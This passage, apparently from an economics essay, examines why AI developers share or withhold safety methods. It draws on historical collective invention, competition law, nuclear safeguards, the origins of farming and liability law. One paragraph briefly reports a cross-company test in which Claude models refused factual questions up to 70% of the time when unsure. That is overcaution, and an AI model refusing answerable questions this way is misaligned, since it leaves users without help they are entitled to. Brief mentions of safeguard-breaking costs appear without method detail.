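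An earlier and narrower count, *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024), found gaps even in research on models before release. Oscar Delaney and colleagues at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, sorted papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. They found few or no papers on dangers that arise when several AI systems interact, on designs that are safe from the start, or on deliberately building flawed models to study them. They also expected companies' incentives to work on these topics to stay weak. Research using deliberately flawed models has since become more active, partly through Anthropic's own work, so the 2024 map is now mainly of historical interest.

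Neither count can measure what companies keep private, and both leave out xAI, Mistral and all Chinese developers. Other evidence suggests that secrecy has grown. The *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had begun delaying strategically important papers on generative AI by six months. Former staff said the company had become reluctant to publish work that might help competitors or make its Gemini models look bad. In July 2025 Calvin French-Owen, an engineer who had just left OpenAI, wrote that the company did more safety work than outsiders realised but had not published much of it.

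### When rivals share freely

Rival firms have sometimes shared technical details freely. *Collective invention* (Allen, 1983) describes this among ironmakers in Cleveland, a district in northern England, between 1850 and 1875. When a firm built a taller blast furnace or blew hotter air into it, it told its competitors how the furnace was built and how much fuel it used. The next firm went slightly further, and over many such steps furnaces grew taller and hotter and used less fuel, though no firm spent much on research.

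Mine owners in Cornwall also shared information about the steam engines that pumped water out of their mines. Nuvolari (2001), in *Collective Invention during the British Industrial Revolution*, says they had grown tired of paying James Watt's firm, which charged a third of the fuel savings from its engine and used its patent to block other people's improvements. The patent expired in 1800. In 1811 a group of mine managers started a monthly report on the design and performance of each engine. By 1844 the average engine raised almost twice as much water per bushel of coal as in 1821. Cornwall had perhaps the most active engineering community in Britain, yet its engineers took out fewer than 2% of the country's steam-engine patents between 1750 and 1852.

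Nuvolari identifies three conditions that favoured sharing in Cornwall, besides the bad experience with Watt. AI developers meet two of them fairly well.

Engineers had little theory to guide them, so they learned by comparing many existing engines. Similarly, AI researchers often can't predict whether a training method will work, so they have to try it.

The engineers also moved from mine to mine, and published results helped the best of them find their next job. AI researchers similarly change employers often and build their reputations on published work.

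The remaining condition was shared ownership. Investors typically held shares in several mines, so they gained when engines improved throughout the district. Some large companies own stakes in AI developers that compete with them, as Google does in Anthropic. But most of the gain from one developer's success goes to its own shareholders, who lose if a rival overtakes it.

Cornwall also had an agreed measure of success, the weight of water an engine could lift one foot with a bushel of coal. AI safety has no equivalent. FAR.AI's estimates of what it costs to break a model's safeguards come closest, but they cover only one kind of danger.

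Sharing also puzzled economists because it should destroy the inventor's profit. If every ironmaker can use the better furnace, competition should push down the price of iron until nobody earns anything extra. Bessen and Nuvolari, in *Diffusing new technology without dissipating rents*, show why that fall in price may take decades. Suppose an old furnace makes a ton of iron for £3 and a new one for £2, ignoring the cost of building them. Until new furnaces can supply the whole market, the old ones keep running and the price stays near £3. The owner of a new furnace therefore earns an extra £1 a ton, even after explaining the design to a neighbour.

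AI developers may be in a similar position while a shortage of computing power limits how much they can sell. A rival with a better filter then takes few of their customers. If so, sharing should become less common as computing becomes plentiful and developers start to compete for the same buyers. Bessen and Nuvolari note that historical episodes of sharing were often temporary, but their analysis concerns methods that cut production costs, so it applies to safety methods only by analogy.

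Firms can also trade knowledge without publishing it. For *Cooperation Between Rivals*, von Hippel (1988) interviewed managers at 11 American companies that made steel from scrap. Ten of the companies routinely traded valuable know-how, sometimes with direct competitors. The exception, Quanex, said it had nothing to learn from the others. An engineer with a problem would phone an engineer at another firm, who would help unless the information was vital to their own company. Some firms even trained a competitor's workers for free. Firms expected a favour in return, and offered valuable know-how only to those that had some of their own to offer.

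Von Hippel suspects that the Cleveland ironmakers also traded knowledge privately, and published only what had stopped being valuable. This is hard to check from written records, but the difference matters for AI because publication reaches every developer, while private trading reaches only those that can offer something in return. Developers with the weakest safeguards have the least to offer, so a trading network would tend to leave out the companies that most need help.

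### How AI developers share today

The main private channel is the Frontier Model Forum. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. In March 2025 the Forum announced that its members had signed an agreement to exchange information about weaknesses in models and ways to exploit them, threats such as attempts to break into a developer's systems, and worrying capabilities that a developer discovers in a model. The members have not published the full agreement, so outsiders can't tell how often the companies use it or whether a warning from one leads the others to change anything.

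The Forum resembles the steelmakers' network. Its members are among the biggest developers, and none of them is a Chinese company. Anyone can read its guides, but they are less detailed than what a member could say in private. It also set up a fund for outside safety research, initially with $10 million, which is tiny compared with what its members spend on AI.

Leading developers cooperated more on safety in 2026. In September, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said the company had been working on safety with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). He compared this to airlines helping one another with safety. The article gives no details of what the three companies had exchanged.

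Developers have also tested each other's models. In the summer of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each ran their own safety tests on the other's public models, with some safeguards switched off, and published the results in August. Anthropic found that OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than its own models to help with simulated misuse, while OpenAI's o3 did well. OpenAI found that Claude models often refused to answer factual questions when they were unsure, up to 70% of the time in one test, while OpenAI's models answered more often and made more mistakes.

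Exchanging safety tests like this can reveal blind spots, because a company tends to test for the failures it has already thought of. It also gives each company a reason to take the other's tests seriously. But both companies had volunteered and already led the scorecards of safety practice, and they exchanged tests rather than defences.

Open testing tools reach more developers. In May 2024 the UK's AI Safety Institute, now called the AI Security Institute, released Inspect, free software for building and running tests of AI models. In October 2025 Anthropic released Petri, in which one AI model holds long test conversations with another and a third scores the results. Working code includes many small decisions that a paper leaves out, so it can pass on some of the tacit knowledge whose absence slows the spread of other methods.

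Some developers also release free defences. Meta's Llama Guard was an early example, and in October 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a downloadable classifier that applies any written policy the user supplies. A developer without a large safety team can use such a tool the week it is released, but will still have to pay for the computing and will lack the examples of real attacks that a large company collects.

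### What competition law forbids

Companies that cooperate on safety must comply with competition law, called antitrust law in the US. The US Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some agreements between competitors almost automatically, such as those to fix prices, divide up customers or limit output. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", weighing an agreement's harm to competition against its benefits.

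Developers are unlikely to break antitrust law by telling each other about a new jailbreak, because doing so doesn't involve agreeing to compete less. Agreeing to delay their next models would be much riskier, since that limits what customers can buy, and good intentions may not protect them. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had banned its members from competing on price. The society argued that cheap engineering would endanger the public, but the court rejected this defence.

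Cooperation on a safety technique can slow its spread, as car makers have shown. In 1969 the US Department of Justice accused the largest American manufacturers of conspiring to hold back equipment that reduces car pollution. They had agreed to share their patents on it without charge, so none of them could gain much by inventing something better. They settled without admitting guilt. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million because they had agreed with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. Daimler escaped a fine because it had reported the agreement.

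Sharing a safety method lets every company do better, but an agreement that they all use it to the same extent can stop any of them from doing better than the rest.

In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), published in November, competition experts considered whether AI companies need special protection if they agree to slow or coordinate the release of new capabilities. The Chamber, a business lobby, quoted seven of the answers anonymously. Most opposed an exemption from the law but wanted guidance from the government's competition agencies. For example, the Department of Justice can issue a business review letter saying whether it intends to challenge a company's plan.

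The experts disagreed about how well existing law would work. One thought the rule of reason could accommodate legitimate cooperation, but warned that industries have often used safety as cover for standards that restrict competition. Another thought the agencies lacked the expertise to weigh safety against competition, and that the engineers' case arguably ruled it out. That expert still preferred guidance to an exemption, because agencies can withdraw outdated guidance more easily than Congress can repeal a law. A third suggested leaving the matter to a standard-setting organisation, a role the planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI might fill. Only one of the quoted experts was open to an exemption.

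Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff have proposed a narrower exemption for sharing information, but not for slowing down. It would cover information about loss of control over AI systems, cyber and biological threats, and attempts by Chinese companies to extract data. Claims Journal reported in September 2026 that the proposal had become part of an annual defence bill. Lehane said that OpenAI saw no need for a waiver to coordinate on safety with Anthropic and Google.

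Competition law therefore looks like a weak explanation for why developers keep safety methods to themselves. It doesn't stop a company from publishing a paper, and the Frontier Model Forum's members agreed to exchange information without an exemption from it. Uncertainty about the law could still make company lawyers overcautious, and clear guidance would help. The law is a much more serious obstacle to an agreed slowdown, which is what the experts were asked about.

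### Sharing across borders

Governments may object to sharing even when companies don't. The closest precedent is nuclear weapons, where each side wanted its enemy's weapons to be safe from accidents and theft but not more useful in war. *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024), by the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, examines when the United States shared technology for making nuclear weapons safer.

One such technology is the permissive action link, a coded lock that prevents anyone from arming a nuclear weapon without authorisation. The United States began installing these locks in the early 1960s. In December 1962 a Pentagon official, John McNaughton, described the idea in a public speech, partly so that the Soviet Union would hear about it. The Americans could encourage the Soviets to build such locks without explaining how their own worked.

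More detailed help was harder to give. In the 1990s the United States declined to give China the technology for these locks. After 2001 it paid for training and equipment to protect Pakistan's weapons but did not provide its own locks. American officials worried about revealing secrets and violating the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, while Pakistan feared that the Americans might secretly include a way to disable its weapons.

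Ding argues that which technologies crossed borders depended on their complexity as well as on political relations. Countries can share a simple safeguard by describing it, but for a complex one their experts have to work closely together, which exposes more secrets and requires more trust. After the Cold War, American and Russian weapons scientists built that kind of trust through years of joint work on protecting nuclear material.

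Some AI safety methods are easier to share than others. An American developer can publish a safety framework or a testing tool, and a Chinese developer can use it the next day. Helping that developer tune a filter on its own model would mean discussing how the model works and which attacks succeed against it. Sharing methods for protecting model weights is even more sensitive, because anyone who learns how a company guards its weights also learns something about how to steal them.

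Sharing AI safety methods looks harder than sharing nuclear locks in one respect, because some of the methods also make the model better, whereas the locks did not increase a weapon's explosive power. But it looks easier in another, because most AI safety research was never secret and companies can share it without a government's help. The Banks–Schiff proposal shows the political difficulty, since it would let American companies share, among other things, information about Chinese companies' attempts to extract their data.

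### Can sharing safety methods raise total risk?

Some critics argue that better safety methods can make the world more dangerous by encouraging developers to release more powerful models, or release them sooner. If a method halves the chance of harm each time someone uses a model, but people then use models three times as much, total harm rises by half. The economist Sam Peltzman argued similarly in 1975 that drivers protected by new car safety equipment drove less carefully, which cancelled out the benefit. Later researchers have mostly found that drivers offset only part of the benefit.

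Learning from human feedback is the best example for critics who say safety research can speed up AI development. Researchers developed it partly to make AI systems do what people want, and it helped turn language models into products that hundreds of millions of people use. The profits from those products now pay for more powerful models. Paul Christiano, who co-wrote the 2017 paper on the method, replied in a 2023 essay that companies would soon have found other ways to make chatbots useful, and that holding back would mostly have delayed progress, which would then have come faster later. Nobody can test either claim directly, but the method's rapid spread after ChatGPT suggests strong demand for such products.

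Another argument against sharing is that if only careful developers adopt a published method and it slows them down, careless developers gain ground. This is a real danger with methods that slow development a lot, and it is a reason to make those methods less burdensome or to require everyone to use them. Secrecy doesn't solve the problem, because a careful developer that invents such a method and uses it alone also falls behind.

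The argument for secrecy also depends on developers waiting if they lack a safety method, but xAI and Google released models whose safeguards FAR.AI could break cheaply. In Gan's model of an AI race, a requirement for more safety research led developers to speed up, but the chance of catastrophe still fell.

Whether sharing a safety method helps depends on the method. If a defect keeps businesses from buying a model, fixing it will lead to more use, and developers will find the fix without much encouragement. Few companies are holding back a model because they lack better protection for its weights or a better test for biological dangers, so sharing those methods is much less likely to speed up a release. A test may even give a developer a reason to postpone one.

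## What did property rights do for agriculture, and does the comparison hold?

Farming may be the oldest case of a method that people understood long before they used it. Hunter-gatherers lived partly on wild plants and knew that seeds grow. Tens of thousands of independent groups existed at the end of the last ice age, but perhaps a dozen took up farming without copying it from others. Bowles and Choi (2016) therefore argue in *The Neolithic Agricultural Revolution* that researchers need to explain why people adopted farming, not how they invented it.

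The economists Samuel Bowles and Jung-Kyoo Choi attribute the adoption of farming to private property. Foragers had little reason to plant a crop until they could expect to keep the harvest. AI developers are in a similar position when they pay for a safety technique that mostly benefits strangers.

### Why so few foragers farmed

Bowles (2011), in *Cultivation of cereals by the first farmers was not more productive*, tested the usual explanation for farming, that it produced more food for less work. Using 15 records of cereals grown by hand and five foraging populations, mostly from the twentieth century, Bowles estimated that farmers got 1,041 kilocalories per hour of work, about 63% of the 1,662 that foragers got. The estimate counts time spent processing food and allows for seed and storage losses. Adjusting for farmers' longer wait and greater risk of a bad year lowers the figure to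 58 or 59%.

Modern data probably make early farming look more productive, relative to foraging, than it was. Grain harvests per seed sown have risen at least fourfold in the last seven centuries, and farmers have pushed the remaining foragers onto poorer land. Early farmers did have more land to choose from, so Bowles raised the farming figures by 8%. The weakest part of the comparison is the small number of foraging populations, whose returns varied widely. The difference between farming and foraging is clear in one statistical test and borderline in another. *Can Marshall plus Malthus explain the evolution of ancient societies?* (Bowles and Bogaard, 2023) cites more recent figures from the economic historian Robert Allen that also show lower returns from farming. Cultivating wild grasses returned 677 kilocalories an hour, compared with 1,088 for harvesting them without cultivation.

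Of 870 small-scale societies that ethnographers described, only 21% got between 35 and 65% of their food from farming and herding. Almost half got at most 15% or at least 85%. One would expect more groups to have mixed farming and foraging, because even if farming's average return was low, planting the best patch near camp could still beat searching for the least rewarding wild food. Bowles and Choi (2019), in *The Neolithic Agricultural Revolution and the Origins of Private Property*, infer that foraging and farming were each stable ways of life and that something made it hard to move from one to the other.

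They think the obstacle was sharing. Foraging groups typically share any food that someone gets in large amounts, such as a big animal or a store of honey. This makes sense for meat, because hunters have good and bad days, but it takes most of a crop away from whoever planted it. About half a century ago, two men of the Batek, a foraging people in Malaysia, tried planting rice. Other members of the group harvested it, and custom required sharing the harvest with everyone, so the two men gave up farming.

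Farmers also have to invest before the harvest. They clear the ground, set aside seed they could have eaten and work for months. A farmer who has to give away half of the crop still supplies all the seed and labor.

### A game about possession

Bowles and Choi build on a game devised by the biologist John Maynard Smith, in which two individuals want the same valuable thing. A Hawk always fights for it. A Dove shares it with another Dove but gives it up to anyone who fights. A Bourgeois player fights for it if it already holds it and gives way if the other player does.

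Suppose the good is worth 4, the loser of a fight suffers an injury worth 6, and each player has an even chance of winning. Two Hawks then get (4 − 6)/2 = −1 each on average. If each player is the holder half of the time, the average payoffs to the player on the left are:

| Player | Against a Hawk | Against a Dove | Against a Bourgeois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawk | −1 | 4 | 1.5 |
| Dove | 0 | 2 | 1 |
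| Bourgeois | −0.5 | 3 | 2 |

When everyone plays Bourgeois, each player gets 2. A player who switched to Hawk would get 1.5, and one who switched to Dove would get only 1, so nobody has a reason to switch. The players never fight, because they always agree on who holds what.

Respect for possession breaks down if it is unclear who possesses what. Several hunters may have tracked the same wounded antelope, and each may feel entitled to it. If Bourgeois players dispute another player's possession with probability m, two who meet get 2 − 3m each on average, while a Dove who meets a Bourgeois player gets 1 − m. The Dove does better once m exceeds one half, so respect for possession no longer sustains itself. Possession of stored grain is much harder to dispute than possession of a wild herd, so farming lowers m.

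To represent foragers, Bowles and Choi replace Hawks and Doves with Civic players, who share with anyone who shares and fight anyone who has refused to. Each player now brings one good to the meeting. With the same numbers and no disputes between Bourgeois players, a lone Bourgeois among Civics gets −1 per meeting, while the Civics get 4 from one another. Playing Bourgeois pays only if the proportion of the group already doing so exceeds

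b* = [V(1 − m) + F(1 + m)] / 2F

where V is the value of the good and F the injury from losing a fight. With V = 4 and F = 6, the threshold is 83% if possession is always clear and 92% if people dispute it half the time. One person who starts defending their property therefore only gets into fights.

Farming and property make each other more attractive. In an invented example, a forager's catch is worth 4, while a farmer uses seed worth 1 to harvest a crop worth 4.5, for a net of 3.5. If both have to share equally with one other person, the forager keeps 2 and the farmer keeps 1.25 after subtracting the seed. If everyone plays Bourgeois instead, but people dispute half of the foraged goods and only a tenth of the crops, a forager's own catch is worth 1.5 to them and a farmer's crop about 3, after average losses from disputes. Farming then leaves a person with about twice as much as foraging,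 although it produces less food.

In this example, farming becomes the better choice once about a third of the group plays Bourgeois, but the strategy doesn't sustain itself until more than 80% do. A group between the two thresholds might start farming, slide back into sharing and then give up farming. Bowles and Choi call this a false start, and they suggest the Batek rice planters and the short-lived taming of Barbary sheep in the Libyan Sahara as examples.

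Groups could still cross the threshold if enough people happened to try the new behaviour at the same time, which is far more likely in a small group. Suppose each person has a 30% chance of trying it in any given period, and the threshold is 83%. A group of four needs all four members to try it at once, which happens in about one period in 120. A group of twelve needs eleven, which happens in about one period in 65,000.

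Settled foragers had an easier route to farming, because they owned houses, stores and equipment that others could recognise as theirs. At Huaca Prieta, on the coast of Peru, people fished with nets and floats that individuals or families probably owned. They later added crops such as lima beans and avocados, and seem to have extended the same ownership rules to their trees and fields. Property did not always lead to farming, however. Native Californians had well-established rights over boats, stores and bead money, but did not farm before Europeans arrived.

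### Replies and rival explanations

Gallagher, Shennan and Thomas (2015), in *Transition to farming more likely for small, conservative groups with property rights*, re-examined a simulation that Bowles and Choi published in 2013. The simulation's results could depend on the settings chosen, because nobody can measure how often people changed groups or fought over food 12,000 years ago. According to the researchers' summary in The Conversation, *Why we think the very first farmers were small groups*, they ran the simulation with 12 million combinations of 11 settings and checked which ones produced many farmers by 9,000 years ago. Groups of about four to six people did best, property rights were important, and farming could spread even if it yielded less food than foraging.

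Their test shows that the result doesn't depend on one lucky choice of numbers, but not that ancient people followed the simulation's rules. Some of the first farming villages also had many more than six people. Bowles and Choi admit that in a settlement of a hundred families, chance experiments might never have produced a change in property rules. They suggest that villagers may have discussed the change and made it together.

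Other explanations for why farming began don't require private property. The economists Gregory Dow and Clyde Reed argue that a cold, dry period from about 12,900 to 11,700 years ago crowded foragers into the few places that still had plenty of food. As wild food there became scarcer, some people turned to planting, and practice then made them better at it. *Spread of the cycles* generalizes this argument. As an area filled up, each additional forager found less to gather, while early farmers could clear more land, so farming became worthwhile at a certain population density.

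The dates are a problem for Dow and Reed's account. Bowles and Bogaard report that weeds found with ancient grain in south-west Asia point to yearly tilling only after about 8500 BCE, more than a thousand years after the cold period ended. Burials also suggest that the region's population was steady or shrinking for almost eight centuries before farming began, so general overcrowding is unlikely, though some places could still have been crowded.

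New evidence has weakened some of Bowles and Choi's claims too. In 2019 they described Ohalo II, where people used wild cereals 23,000 years ago, as another false start. Bowles and the archaeologist Amy Bogaard now accept that its inhabitants gathered cereals from untilled ground. It is also uncertain whether property came before farming. In *Coevolution of farming and private property during the early Holocene* (2013), Bowles and Choi proposed that the two developed together. By 2019 they thought that property probably came first. But Bowles and Bogaard find that private storage and cultivation appeared in south-west Asia at more or less the same time, which fits the 2013 account better.

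Freeman (2016), in *The Socioecology of Territory Size and a "Work-Around" Hypothesis*, proposes that farming helped people live in larger groups. Large groups are better at defence and at sharing information, but their members argue more about who may use which resources. Farming produces more food on less land, so each person can control their own supply without leaving the group. Freeman predicted that farmers' territories would grow with population at the same rate as foragers' territories, but that farmers would need less land per person. Data from 61 farming societies fit both predictions. However, the data can't show why the first farmers started, because they come from recent societies that already farmed.

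Freeman's hypothesis and the property explanation are compatible, since farming reduced quarrels in both. The causes may also have differed from place to place. *Unravelling domestication*, the introduction to a collection of research on the subject, casts doubt on whether any single cause can explain farming in settings as different as tropical forests and high mountains. The most useful claim for AI is a narrower one, that people invest less in a harvest if they expect others to take it, and researchers can test it by studying living farmers.

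### Secure land and breeders' rights

A cocoa tree takes several years to bear fruit. A farmer with a 10% chance each year of losing the land has a 59% chance of still holding it after five years, compared with 95% if the yearly risk is 1%. Secure tenure, meaning confidence that nobody will take the land away, should therefore encourage planting. It also lets a farmer borrow against the land, or sell it and recover the value of the trees.

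In 1995 the economist Timothy Besley published a study of these effects in two regions of Ghana. Some farmers could sell or rent out a plot as they wished, while others needed their family's approval or couldn't do so at all. In Wassa, a cocoa-growing area, farmers were more likely to plant trees on plots over which they had more rights. The evidence from Anloga, where farmers grow shallots, was weaker. Cause and effect are hard to separate, because planting trees can also strengthen a farmer's claim to the land. Besley used statistical methods to allow for this, and the effect in Wassa remained.

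Markus Goldstein and Christopher Udry later found a similar pattern elsewhere in Ghana. Farmers need to rest their fields to restore the soil, but other people may claim a field that is not in use. People with local power could rest their land longer without losing it, so they got larger harvests. Formal titles may therefore matter less than whether neighbours and local authorities respect a claim.

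A farmer with secure land rights keeps the extra grain from a better variety, but the breeder earns nothing from seed that farmers reproduce themselves. Hybrid corn solved this problem because replanting the harvest gives uneven plants and a lower yield, so most farmers buy new seed every year. Companies could also keep the parent lines secret, which stopped competitors from making the same hybrid.

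Wheat breeders have no such natural protection. Wheat grain produces plants much like the parent, so a farmer can buy a new variety once and replant it for years. In 1970 Congress tried to provide similar protection by law. The Plant Variety Protection Act gave breeders the exclusive right to sell seed of new varieties, originally for 17 years. But it let farmers save seed for their own fields and, until Congress changed the law in 1994, sell some of it to neighbours.

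The economists Julian Alston and Raymond Venner examined the law's effect on wheat in 2002. Contrary to their expectations, they found no sign that private companies had invested more in breeding, though public spending on wheat breeding did rise. The law did not appear to raise yields, either in trials or on farms. Private varieties nonetheless grew from 3% of American wheat acreage in 1970 to 30% in the 1990s, and Alston and Venner concluded that companies had mainly used the law as a marketing tool. Their findings show that a legal right may do little if its holder can't stop people from copying. They don't prove that breeders' rights are useless, because the exceptions in this law made the rights weak.

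These arrangements reward different people. Possession and secure tenure reward whoever adopts a method, while hybrid seed and breeders' rights reward whoever invents it.

| Arrangement | What its holder controls | Who gains | Nearest equivalent for an AI developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private possession | This year's crop | The farmer who plants | Charging customers more for a reliable model |
| Secure tenure | Future crops | The farmer who improves the land | Expecting to stay in business until a safeguard pays off |
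| Hybrid seed | The supply of good seed | The breeder | Keeping a filter's training data secret |
| Plant variety protection | The right to sell seed | The breeder | A patent on a safety method |

Hybrid corn spread quickly because both seed companies and farmers profited from it. Companies could sell new seed every year, and the farmers who bought it kept the gains from a larger harvest. Griliches's adoption curves therefore show how hybrid corn spread where people already had property rights in crops and land.

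### Can a developer fence the benefits of safety?

None of these works on farming draws a comparison with AI safety, so the comparison is an analogy with no research of its own behind it. The closest is *Kudunomics* (Bowles, 2009), the summary of a lecture that likens good ideas to the kudu, a large African antelope, because a hunt is uncertain, nobody can fence the animal in advance, and it is wasteful not to share the meat. Bowles asked whether intellectual property rights would "domesticate the kudu", but the examples were drugs, songs and software. The summary of the 2013 simulation, *Coevolution of farming and private property during the early Holocene*, also suggests applying its approach to "the information revolution today", but does not mention AI safety.

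Knowledge of a safety method is much like the kudu, because research may fail and every developer can use a published method at the same time. Stronger patents on safety methods would reward inventors, as breeders' rights were meant to, but developers already leave many free methods unused.

Possession is the more relevant comparison, because it rewards adopters. A forager plants only if their own share of the harvest is worth more than the work, just as a developer meets the adoption condition only if its own benefits cover its costs. In the earlier example, a safety method brings society 105 and the developer 15, so the developer receives about 14% of the benefit. A rice planter who shares a harvest equally with 19 other people keeps 5%, but private possession could raise that share to nearly 100%. Possession required only a crop that someone could store and neighbours who respected the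 owner's claim.

A developer can't do the same with a safeguard. It can charge customers for reliability, but it can't withhold the protection from strangers who don't pay.

Farmers have faced this problem too, and they needed collective action even though they owned their crops. Black stem rust, a fungus that destroys wheat, can spend part of its life on barberry bushes. A farmer who dug up a barberry also protected the neighbours' wheat, and people who grew the bush in town gardens had no wheat to lose. In 1918 the US government and 13 states began a campaign to destroy the bushes, and sent workers onto private land to do it.

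Private bargaining could settle a pollution dispute between a factory and the farm next door, but an AI developer can't negotiate with everyone whom a misused model might harm. Some economists would say that the answer is more property rights. In 1960 Ronald Coase argued that if bargaining is easy, people can settle problems such as pollution privately once the law makes clear who has the right to do what. If everyone had a right not to be exposed to a dangerous model, a developer would have to buy their permission or make the model safer, but most people couldn't judge what their permission was worth.

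A substitute for the fence must therefore return some of the safeguard's value to the developer that uses it, or penalize developers that don't. Buyers can reward developers by paying more for safer models, and courts and regulators can penalize them through damages and fines. Rewards are hard to set because nobody sees the accidents that a safeguard prevents. Damages avoid this problem because a court can examine an accident that has happened, but they come too late if the accident is a catastrophe.

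Model weights are an exception, because a developer can keep others from using them. The weights of a leading model may have cost billions of dollars to produce, and a thief could use them to compete with their owner, so protecting them is in the developer's own interest, up to a point. If the property explanation is right, developers should adopt basic security practices more readily than misuse filters. The best available written commitments fit this prediction, since they are stronger on theft than on misuse, but public evidence of what companies actually do is weak, so the question remains open.

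Self-interest would probably also leave security too low. A company will spend enough to protect its own investment from likely thieves, but not enough to prevent the harm that a stolen model could do to everyone else. Developers that publish their weights have decided that they gain more by sharing them than by restricting access.

Private property helped farming spread because it rewarded the people who farmed, even though the health of early farmers declined in many places. In the same way, a substitute for property rights that rewards developers for passing a test will spread whatever passes the test. If the test is a poor measure of safety, developers may become no safer.

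### Why one careful developer is not enough

Bowles and Choi distinguish adopting a technology from changing an institution. Barley grows about as well whatever the neighbours plant, but you benefit from respecting other people's property only if most of them respect yours.

The same distinction applies to AI safety. A developer can run a misuse filter and get whatever benefit it brings even if no other developer uses one, but it can't create a system that rewards careful companies on its own. A safety certificate, for example, is worth little if only one company has it and customers don't know what it means. If most companies have one, customers may start to ask why the others don't, which gives those companies more reason to get it.

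Partial adoption may therefore be unstable. The leading developers' retreat from their promises to pause looks like one of Bowles and Choi's false starts, in which some people change their behaviour but too few join them for the change to benefit them. But the companies may instead have decided that the promises were badly designed, or may never have expected to keep them.

The large AI developers number only about a dozen and can discuss a change in advance, rather than wait for most of their competitors to change by chance. The inhabitants of the first farming villages may have done the same, although competition law limits what developers may agree to. Developers also live under governments, which early farmers did not. Bowles and Bogaard put the average gap between the first farming and the first states at 4,800 years. A legislature can give every developer in its country the same obligation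 on the same day, so none has to go first.

No such authority governs both American and Chinese developers, so the critical-mass problem is harder to solve between countries. In the formula for b*, clearer possession lowers the share of a group that must adopt property rights before they sustain themselves, from 92% to 83% in the earlier example. The equivalent for AI would be making it easier to tell who is keeping to an agreement. If developers can reliably check one another's safeguards, they will have fewer disputes about who is cheating, and an agreement may survive with fewer members.

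## Can liability and insurance make developers adopt safety methods?

Courts can make a developer pay for harming strangers, even though it can't charge them for protection. This legal duty, called liability, raises s, the share of the harm that the developer bears. In the earlier example, a safety method costs $30 million a year, adds $5 million to the value of the product and prevents $100 million of expected harm. The developer declines the method because it bears only a tenth of that harm, but it would adopt the method if s reached 0.25.

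Courts could bring this about by making the developer pay for a small part of the harm to strangers. Strangers bear the other $90 million, and if they recovered a sixth of it, s would rise to 0.25. If the method cost more, say $60 million, strangers would have to recover half of their losses.

Even a sixth can be hard to reach, because several obstacles combine to reduce what victims recover. Suppose half of the victims can find out whose model harmed them, half of those win in court, and the developer can pay 60% of what it owes. Strangers then recover 15% of their losses, which is just under a sixth, so the developer still declines the method.

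### Negligence and strict liability

Under negligence, a company pays only if it took less care than a reasonable company would have, and the victim has to prove this. Under strict liability, it pays for the harm it causes no matter how careful it was. American courts apply negligence to most accidents, but they apply strict liability to abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting with explosives, and to some defective products.

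In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand set out a well-known test of reasonable care that compares the cost of a precaution with the expected harm it would prevent. By this test, the developer in the example is negligent, because it could have prevented $100 million of harm for $30 million. Trout points out that in practice courts mostly compare a company's conduct with the best practice in its industry.

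This matters most for a method that no rival uses yet. The table assumes that strangers suffer $150 million in expected harm a year without the method and $50 million with it. It also assumes that they recover everything the law entitles them to and that the developer has no other losses. The method's net cost to the developer is $25 million, after deducting $5 million of added product value.

| Legal rule | Yearly cost with the method | Yearly cost without it | Does the developer adopt? |
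|---|---|---|---|
| No liability | $25 million | $0 | No |
| Negligence, judged by what rivals do (none uses the method) | $25 million | $0 | No |
| Negligence, judged by costs and benefits | $25 million | $150 million | Yes |
| Strict liability | $75 million | $150 million | Yes |

If courts judge negligence by industry custom, liability gives the first developer to consider a method no added reason to adopt it. Once most rivals use the method, a developer without it faces the full $150 million. This kind of liability can therefore speed adoption only after a method is already common.

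Weighing costs and benefits avoids this problem but is hard for a court. Victims have to name a precaution that the developer should have taken, and a judge or jury has to decide whether it was worth the money. In cases about AI models, the developer holds most of the evidence. Strict liability leaves the comparison to the developer, which knows more. The developer also still has to pay for the remaining $50 million of harm, so it has a reason to look for better precautions.

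Strict liability may lead a developer to withhold a model that does more good than harm, because the developer keeps only part of the model's benefit to society but could have to pay for all of the harm.

### Tugboats without working radios

The classic case on industry custom concerns a technology that was slow to spread. Whitney's *The T.J. Hooper*, which quotes the court's opinion at length, describes how the tugs Montrose and T.J. Hooper were towing coal barges from Virginia to New York in March 1928. Around midnight on 8 March, in fair weather, they passed the Delaware Breakwater, where they could have sheltered. By noon the next day they were in a gale. Two barges began to leak off the New Jersey coast and later sank, after rescuers had taken off the crews.

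A radio station at Arlington broadcast weather forecasts. The master of another tow got the gist of the morning forecast, saw that the barometer was falling and took shelter at the breakwater, and three more tows followed him. The evening forecast warned of even stronger winds. The crews of the Montrose and the Hooper heard neither forecast because their radios didn't work. The radios belonged to crew members, who used them partly as a toy, and the tugs' owner neither supplied nor checked them.

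Only one tug line supplied its boats with radios, so the tug owner had done what nearly every competitor did. In 1932 a federal appeals court held the owner liable anyway. Learned Hand accepted in his opinion that common practice is usually reasonable, but wrote that an entire industry "may have unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices" and that courts must decide for themselves what care requires. A suitable radio was cheap and fairly reliable. The barge owner was also at fault for barely examining the pumps, so the tug owner owed only half the damages for each lost barge.

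Hand also pointed out that tugs had no settled custom about radios, since some had them and others didn't. He thought a court could then side with the companies that had considered the device necessary. By that reasoning, each developer that adopts a safety method early gives plaintiffs evidence against those that haven't. Someone harmed through a model with no misuse classifier could point out that Anthropic runs one with about 1% more computing.

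The people who sued over the barges were customers of the tug company or owners of the cargo. In 1992 the legal scholar Richard Epstein argued that courts should usually respect customs that form between businesses and their customers, because both sides lose money if the custom is bad. Third parties have no influence on an industry's customs, so even on Epstein's view, a developer shouldn't be able to excuse harming them by showing that its rivals were equally careless.

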